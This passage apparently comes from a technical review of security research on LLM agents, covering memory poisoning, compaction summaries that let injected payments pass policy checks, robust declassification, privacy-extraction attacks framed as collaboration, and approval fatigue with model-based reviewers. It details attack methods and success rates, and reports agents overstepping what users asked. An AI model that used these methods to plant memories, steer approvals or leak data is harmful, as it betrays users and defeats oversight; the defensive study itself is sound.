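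Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, studied such attacks systematically. They identify four ways for text to get into long-term memory:

- A piece of text explicitly tells the agent to remember something.
- The system prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the model decides what qualifies.
- The agent condenses a long conversation and stores the result.
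- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

Each has weaknesses that an outsider can exploit without access to the memory. For example, instructions to save "important" information are vague, and usually no program checks an entry before the agent stores it. Reusable procedures are especially risky because the agent follows them step by step. If the agent also revises them after each use, it may treat a planted step as tested and build later steps around it.

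The researchers ran 3,240 test cases on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. They first checked whether the agent stored the attacker's message in memory. If it did, they started a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent followed the message. The table's "followed" columns cover only the cases where the agent had stored the message.

| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: stored | Followed | HERMES: stored | Followed |
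|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| An instruction triggered by the user's next "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A claim repeated until a summary keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| A false record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A harmful step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

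Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both systems used the same model, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more freely and copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Under Narisetty and colleagues' strict rule, HERMES is putting untrusted content (stored memory) in a trusted place (the system prompt).

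Prompt injection detectors missed many of these attacks. PromptArmor, the best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested, caught 67.7% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. It caught 84.4% of attacks with an obvious signal, such as an instruction to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't help.

The figures come from a single model. In some settings, including email and web browsing, the researchers gave the agent the planted text in a block marked as untrusted instead of having it fetch the text with a tool. A real agent might do better or worse.

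How long planted text stays effective depends on how the memory works. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one text in a tool result in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They compared five memory systems using GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column gives the results for planted text that another model had improved for each memory system.

| Memory system | Stored at least part of the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried out the attack | With improved text |
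|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Graphiti stored the text almost every time but retrieved it much less often than the other systems did, because it returns short facts about relationships between things instead of the original record. Mem0 often lost the text earlier, when it extracted facts to save.

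Yang and colleagues also found that planted text spreads within memory. An agent that retrieves the text and acts on it may save a record of what it did, and that record also contains the attack. Deleting the supplier's original message would leave this copy behind. The copy looks like the agent's own experience, so a label based on who wrote the entry would wrongly attribute the supplier's text to the agent.

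In a harder test, the agent's memory already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation. The attack affected no more than 5.3% of later tasks in any system and none in Letta. But it still succeeded at least once in 45.2% of runs with Memora, which may be enough for an attacker who wants only one order total.

Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each memory entry came from, so that an agent can give less weight to entries from untrusted sources, but they didn't test this. NeuroTaint can trace some influence across sessions, but only after the agent has acted. Labels in memory would also bring back label creep. If the assistant saves one note about a whole session, and that session included the supplier's message, the note is untrusted even where it records the user's own preferences. To avoid this, the developer would have to save the user's statements separately.

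### When a summary takes the user's place

A long session can lose labels even if the agent doesn't store anything in memory or delegate to other agents. When a conversation nears the model's length limit, the program running the agent has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 100 automatic compactions in Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents. Each time, the program put the summary back into the conversation as a user message.

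This matters for defences such as Progent, which derive the agent's permissions from the user's request. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and a transaction record contains a planted request for a payment. Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent next reads the summary as the latest user message and writes a rule that permits exactly that payment.

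Progent changed its policies because of where the summary appeared. In tests on banking tasks, a summary in the user's position led Progent to grant new permissions in 21 of 30 cases, and 16 of the new policies included the attacker's account or other identifier. When the same summaries appeared as tool output, they changed no policy in 28 cases. In 100 attacks run to the end with a small model writing the summaries, 31 succeeded after compaction under Progent, compared with 33 with no defence.

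Fei and colleagues had changed Progent to write a new policy for each request. Without that change, Progent writes one policy at the start of each session, and a later summary can't affect that policy. But with a policy fixed at the start, the agent completed the user's second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 with a new policy per request, so a developer would have good reason to make the same change.

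Better models don't remove the problem. Newer models flagged planted instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's identifier, but they rarely flagged planted data. In one test, the user gave their landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which listed a different account as fact. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when GPT-4o wrote them and 59% when GPT-5.5 did. Policies based on the user's own words never allowed it.

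Fei and colleagues prove that this is a limit on any system that sees text without knowing who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that the system permits an action based on a genuine record, and p_A the probability that it permits one based on a forgery. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

where P_L and P_A describe the texts the system would see in the genuine and forged cases, and TV measures how different they are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (never alike). If the attacker's notice looks exactly like a real one, the right-hand side is zero, and the system has to accept both equally often. A planted instruction to an AI agent is easier to spot because real notices don't contain one.

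### Restoring the user's own words

The fix is to give the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, while the policy writer receives only what the user typed. A program called a gate enforces this:

1. When a user message arrives, trusted software attaches a cryptographic tag that the agent can't forge.
2. At compaction, the software copies all tagged messages word for word and signs the ordered list.
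3. Before Progent writes a policy, the gate checks the tags, the order and that no message is missing. If any check fails, the policy permits no tool calls.

The order and completeness checks matter because an attacker could also misuse genuine messages, by replaying an old request to pay someone or removing the message in which the user cancelled it.

Fei and colleagues tested the gate on 40 AgentDojo cases with planted text.

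| Policy based on | What the agent reads | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | The summary, as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| The latest request only | The summary, as tool output | 0 | 18 |
| The gate | The summary, as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| The gate | The summary, as tool output | 0 | 19 |
| The gate | The user's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| The original request, no compaction | The full conversation | 2 | 27 |

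Simply moving the summary out of the user's position did almost as well here as adding the gate. But it failed in the rent test, where the user's latest message asked for the rent to be paid without repeating the account number, so the policy allowed payment to anyone. With the gate, the policy writer also had the earlier message containing the landlord's account. An agent running on GPT-5.4 mini tried to pay the attacker in 34 of 80 cases, and the gate's policy blocked every attempt. Under the policy written without the gate, payments to the attacker went through in 33 of 80 cases.

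OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex on 15 October 2026. Guardian, a reviewer that checks Codex's actions against what the user authorised, now treats summaries as the assistant's words. When the researchers edited a saved summary to claim that the user had authorised a payment, the earlier version of Guardian approved 5 of 33 calls and the new one approved none. Within a single running program, the researchers' own version of this filter worked as well as the gate. But the filter accepted old user messages that an attacker had replayed through a file the agent could write to, while the gate rejected them. The gate also withstood eight kinds of attack designed against it.

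The researchers tested the gate on replayed sessions and haven't yet built it into a product. The design should extend to memory and delegation, where the same mistake occurs. In all 78 subagent transcripts they examined, Claude Code delivered the parent agent's instructions as a user message.

An attacker can still block work by damaging the records, since the gate then permits nothing. The gate also can't help when the user leaves a decision to a document. If the user asks the assistant to pay the account listed in the landlord's notice, the user's request contains no account number to check against, so the company would have to verify that the notice came from the landlord.

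## Deciding what may be released, and who approves it

The assistant can complete the Dana task without sending private data outside the company, but some requests require it. If a user asks the assistant to send the order total to the company's outside auditor, a system that strictly enforced its labels would refuse, because the auditor isn't among the people who may see the total. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic point out in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* that real systems release some sensitive information as part of their normal work, so noninterference is too strong a requirement in practice.

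A usable labelling system therefore needs two kinds of exception:

- Declassification deliberately loosens a confidentiality label. For example, the user adds the auditor to the readers of the order total.
- Endorsement deliberately raises an integrity label. For example, the user phones the supplier to confirm a new bank account number, then marks the number as trusted so that the assistant can pay it.

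PACT's overrides for specific failed checks are also exceptions of this kind. Each exception turns off a protection, so an attacker who can trigger one doesn't need to defeat the labels.

### Releases that an attacker can't steer

The classical safeguard comes from Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*. A declassification is robust if an attacker can affect neither what the system releases nor whether it releases anything. Myers and colleagues explain this with a short program, in which z is secret and y is public:

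if x then y := declassify(z)

An attacker who can change x decides whether the release happens, and one who can change z, perhaps by getting a different secret copied into it, decides what the program releases. If the attacker can change neither, the release is robust.

The same test works for requests to the office assistant.

| The user's request | What the supplier's message can affect | Robust? |
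|---|---|---|
| Send the auditor the order total | Nothing | Yes |
| Send the auditor the total if the supplier has confirmed delivery | Whether the total goes out | No |
| Send the auditor the figures the supplier mentions | Which figures go out | No |
| Send the total to the auditor's address in the supplier's message | Who receives the total | No |

When every release is robust, an attacker who interferes with the system learns no more than one who only watches it, so a reviewer only has to check that the releases are right when nobody is attacking. But a robust release can still be unwise, as it probably is when a user tells the assistant to send the auditor the entire finance folder.

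Ordinary access control gives a weaker guarantee because it doesn't prevent confused deputy attacks. As Myers and colleagues note, it can stop an attacker from declassifying data directly, but not from influencing a program that has the right to declassify it.

FIDES already allows some robust releases. Under the policy tested on AgentDojo, the email to the auditor would pass if no untrusted text had entered the context.

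The request that depends on the supplier's confirmation is harder to handle because it is reasonable but not robust. For such cases, Myers and colleagues define a looser condition, qualified robustness, which lets untrusted data influence a release in a limited way after an explicit endorsement. They prove that a compiler can enforce either condition by checking a program before it runs. For this kind of check to work on an agent, the agent's plan must be written as code.

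### Attacks that look like ordinary collaboration

In the cases so far, the attacker's text competes with the user's request. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that is supposed to answer outsiders and has to decide what each may know. In the main example, Jane's assistant holds Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife, Emily, tries to get it.

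One defence, SPR-D2, is a carefully written system prompt. When someone asks for information, the model must check who the sender is, ask the person concerned for consent, and wait for an answer from that person's own account. With this prompt, the model leaked only 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items under older attacks that relied on pressure and faked consent.

But this procedure starts only if the model recognises a request for information. Three new attacks avoid looking like one:

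- In the *shared work* attack, the outsider creates a shared document and invites the assistant to fill in its section.
- In the *clean-up* attack, the outsider lists true and false statements about someone and has the assistant delete the wrong ones. The assistant writes nothing sensitive, but the statements it leaves are confirmed. The outsider needs to know enough to draw up the list.
- In the *split* attack, a message asks only for a short confirmation, while a shared page elsewhere asks for the details. The assistant doesn't connect the two.

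The supplier could use the first of these by sharing a planning sheet with a blank space for the current order total.

The table shows the share of sensitive items leaked across 105 scenarios, each run three times. SPR-D1 is a simpler prompt than SPR-D2, the PrivacyLens prompt reminds the model of privacy norms, and FAN-LCF uses a model to filter what the assistant sends. FLOWSEAL is the researchers' own defence. The last row gives the share of harmless tasks completed.

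| | SPR-D1 | SPR-D2 | PrivacyLens prompt | FAN-LCF | FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared work | 31.8% | 52.2% | 89.9% | 62.2% | 0.5% |
| Clean-up | 54.7% | 75.6% | 67.7% | 54.2% | 2.3% |
| Split | 13.3% | 43.8% | 43.8% | 63.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 75.9% | 44.7% | 56.8% | 25.1% | 72.4% |

SPR-D2 is the more elaborate of the two SPR prompts, but it did worse than SPR-D1 against all three attacks. An automated search produced SPR-D2 by strengthening the prompt against previously seen attacks.

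Shim and colleagues say that their attacks involve no prompt injection. Whether they do depends on the definition. The shared pages contain instructions from an outsider, but none of the attacks has to override the user's request, and this assistant's job includes responding to outsiders.

### FLOWSEAL's check outside the conversation

FLOWSEAL moves the decision out of the conversation that the attacker can influence. It works as follows:

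1. The owner, or a program, registers each sensitive record with its text, its owner and the people who may see it. This information comes from sources such as email sender fields and document access lists, so the assistant's model doesn't have to judge what is sensitive.
2. When the assistant reads something, a program notes which registered records appear in it. Text derived from two records needs permission for both.
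3. Every tool call that writes or shares data goes through an interceptor, which is ordinary code. It allows calls to trusted recipients and refuses calls to blocked ones.
4. If the recipient is unknown, the interceptor calls a separate model. This model receives only the protected records and the proposed text, and answers "safe" or "blocked".
5. After a block, the assistant can rewrite the text or ask the owner for consent. If the owner agrees, the interceptor lets those records go to that recipient.

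With ℓ for a label, c for the content and d for the destination, the rule is

allow the write only if ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or check(c, d) = safe

The paper calls step 4 declassification, but the step is meant to clear only text that contains no secrets. This reduces label creep, so an assistant that has read the order total could still write to the supplier about a delivery date. The real declassification happens in step 5, where the owner decides.

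Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the separate model wrongly answers "safe". The guarantee therefore depends on a model's judgement. When they replaced that model with a rule that always answered "safe", leakage in the shared work attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. With a rule that always answered "blocked", the assistant completed none of the harmless tasks, because every outside recipient counted as unknown. (This version still scored 1.3% leakage, so differences of about a point may not mean much.)

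Across all eight attacks in the main tests, FLOWSEAL leaked between 0% and 3.3% of items. In a small test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the clean-up attack leaked no items against FLOWSEAL and 34.7% against PrivacyChecker, a defence in which a model gives advice that the assistant can ignore.

None of the harmless tasks behind the 72.4% utility figure required private information, so the figure doesn't show how well FLOWSEAL handles legitimate releases of private data. In a separate test, the requests were legitimate and the owner had been told to consent when asked. FLOWSEAL delivered only 32.7% of the records, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the SPR prompts and FAN-LCF. The assistant asked for consent less often under FLOWSEAL (0.71 times per run, against 0.92 to 1.01), but that explains only part of the gap, because it also delivered fewer records each time it asked. In its current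 form, FLOWSEAL is much better at preventing wrong releases than at making right ones, so the auditor would often not receive the order total.

The separate model sometimes misses paraphrased secrets. FLOWSEAL also let through a health detail that nobody had registered as sensitive. The researchers expect that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless, much as Radware spelled out secrets one web request at a time.

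The paper sets prompt injection aside, partly because OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails six times less often than a model from four months earlier. That is a weak reason, because Anthropic found that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The interceptor should still see every call from a hijacked assistant. But the separate model reads text that the assistant wrote, and an attacker who controls the assistant can shape that text to get a "safe" answer. The paper's tests don't measure how well the check would resist such an attack.

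Shim and colleagues also claim that a language model does all the enforcement in FIDES, which would expose it to their attacks, but in Costa and colleagues' design ordinary code makes the checks. With correct labels, the permitted-flow check should block the order total from a page the supplier can read, however the supplier words the request. FLOWSEAL adds a way to let harmless text through after the model has read a secret.

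### Counting the approvals an agent needs

Many agents leave these decisions to the user by asking for approval before each consequential action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that researchers usually evaluate labelling defences unfairly, by comparing a labelled agent that gets no approvals with an undefended agent that acts freely. A cautious company would make the undefended agent ask for approval first.

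The paper proposes two measures. Let v be the number of tool calls in a run that fail the policy check, and so need a person's approval:

- human-in-the-loop load = the sum of v over all tasks the agent completed
- TCR@k = tasks completed with v ≤ k ÷ all tasks

TCR is the task completion rate, and TCR@0 is the share of tasks an agent completes without asking anyone. The table shows results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. The agent without labels needs approval for every consequential call.

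| Agent | Approvals over all completed tasks | Completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA, the paper's own agent, is a version of FIDES whose planning model is given the labels and the policies. Before opening a variable that contains untrusted text, the agent has to explain why and list the tool calls it plans to make next. With a different model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

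PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once rather than approve ten calls. The metric counts an endorsement and a single approval as one interruption each, but an endorsement permits more. If the email also contained a planted request that the user overlooked, the agent could carry it out without asking again. PRUDENTIA has no equivalent option for declassifying data in bulk, because whether a release is appropriate usually depends on the particular case.

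On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Attacks diverted the unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the website. But the design should score perfectly on these tasks, because the user only asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, which never requires the agent to read untrusted text to choose its next step.

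The metrics assume that the user approves every call needed for a legitimate task and stops every call that an attacker caused. Labels don't have to be perfect under that assumption, because the user makes the right decision on every call sent for approval.

### What the user sees

In PRUDENTIA, ordinary code decides when to ask the user for approval, so an attacker can't suppress the request but may still influence what it shows. In the Dana case, a request to approve the leak would show a short email and an outside address, and the supplier could choose an address that resembles the auditor's. The researchers leave the design of these requests to later work, but suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data. Stating that the address came from the supplier's message would help the user more than showing the address alone.

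Coding agents have a similar problem, because they usually show the user a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking. In 31, the approval request was uninformative. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

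People also find some requests less worrying than they should. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to allow an action if it only read data. Yet both the planted request and the order total reach the office assistant through reading, even though reading changes nothing by itself. More reassuringly, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

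### How often people check

Almost half of those respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully. They could choose more than one answer, and 33.6% said they skim the requests, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they have become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own care, so they are probably less careful than these figures suggest.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't show that users fail to check them. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

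Anthropic used this result to justify replacing user approval with its own product. The testers were also not risking their own files, and someone looking after a real finance folder might be more careful. But even if the true refusal rate were three times as high as the measured one, people would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

The decline over a session supports asking less often, but that probably won't be enough, because even testers who had seen few requests approved about five out of six dangerous commands. The kind of question may matter more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but they show that people don't approve everything automatically.

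Users can also write rules in advance to reduce the number of approval requests. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

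The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent acted. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

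The agent in this study overstepped without an attacker, and the three groups' systems differed in several ways. The result still counts against the idea that people who see fewer requests will necessarily judge them better. It also shows the value of a firm rule, because someone who has decided that the order total never goes to a supplier doesn't have to notice the one bad email in a long list.

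### Letting a model approve

Some developers now give the approval decision to a model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps.

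Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. The testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their judgement to that of its classifier would have made little difference. In a separate test by Apollo Research, a safety company, the classifier missed 12% of deliberately malicious actions before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

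The evidence on prompt injection is harder to interpret. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence about what the classifier adds. The attacks had also been tuned to an older Claude model and not to auto mode. A similar reviewer in Codex had a clearer effect with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

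A classifier like this judges actions better than a tired user does, but an attacker can try to mislead it, as Nasr and colleagues did with other classifiers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Under the same rule, an office assistant couldn't send the order total to the auditor, so the user would have to write that email.
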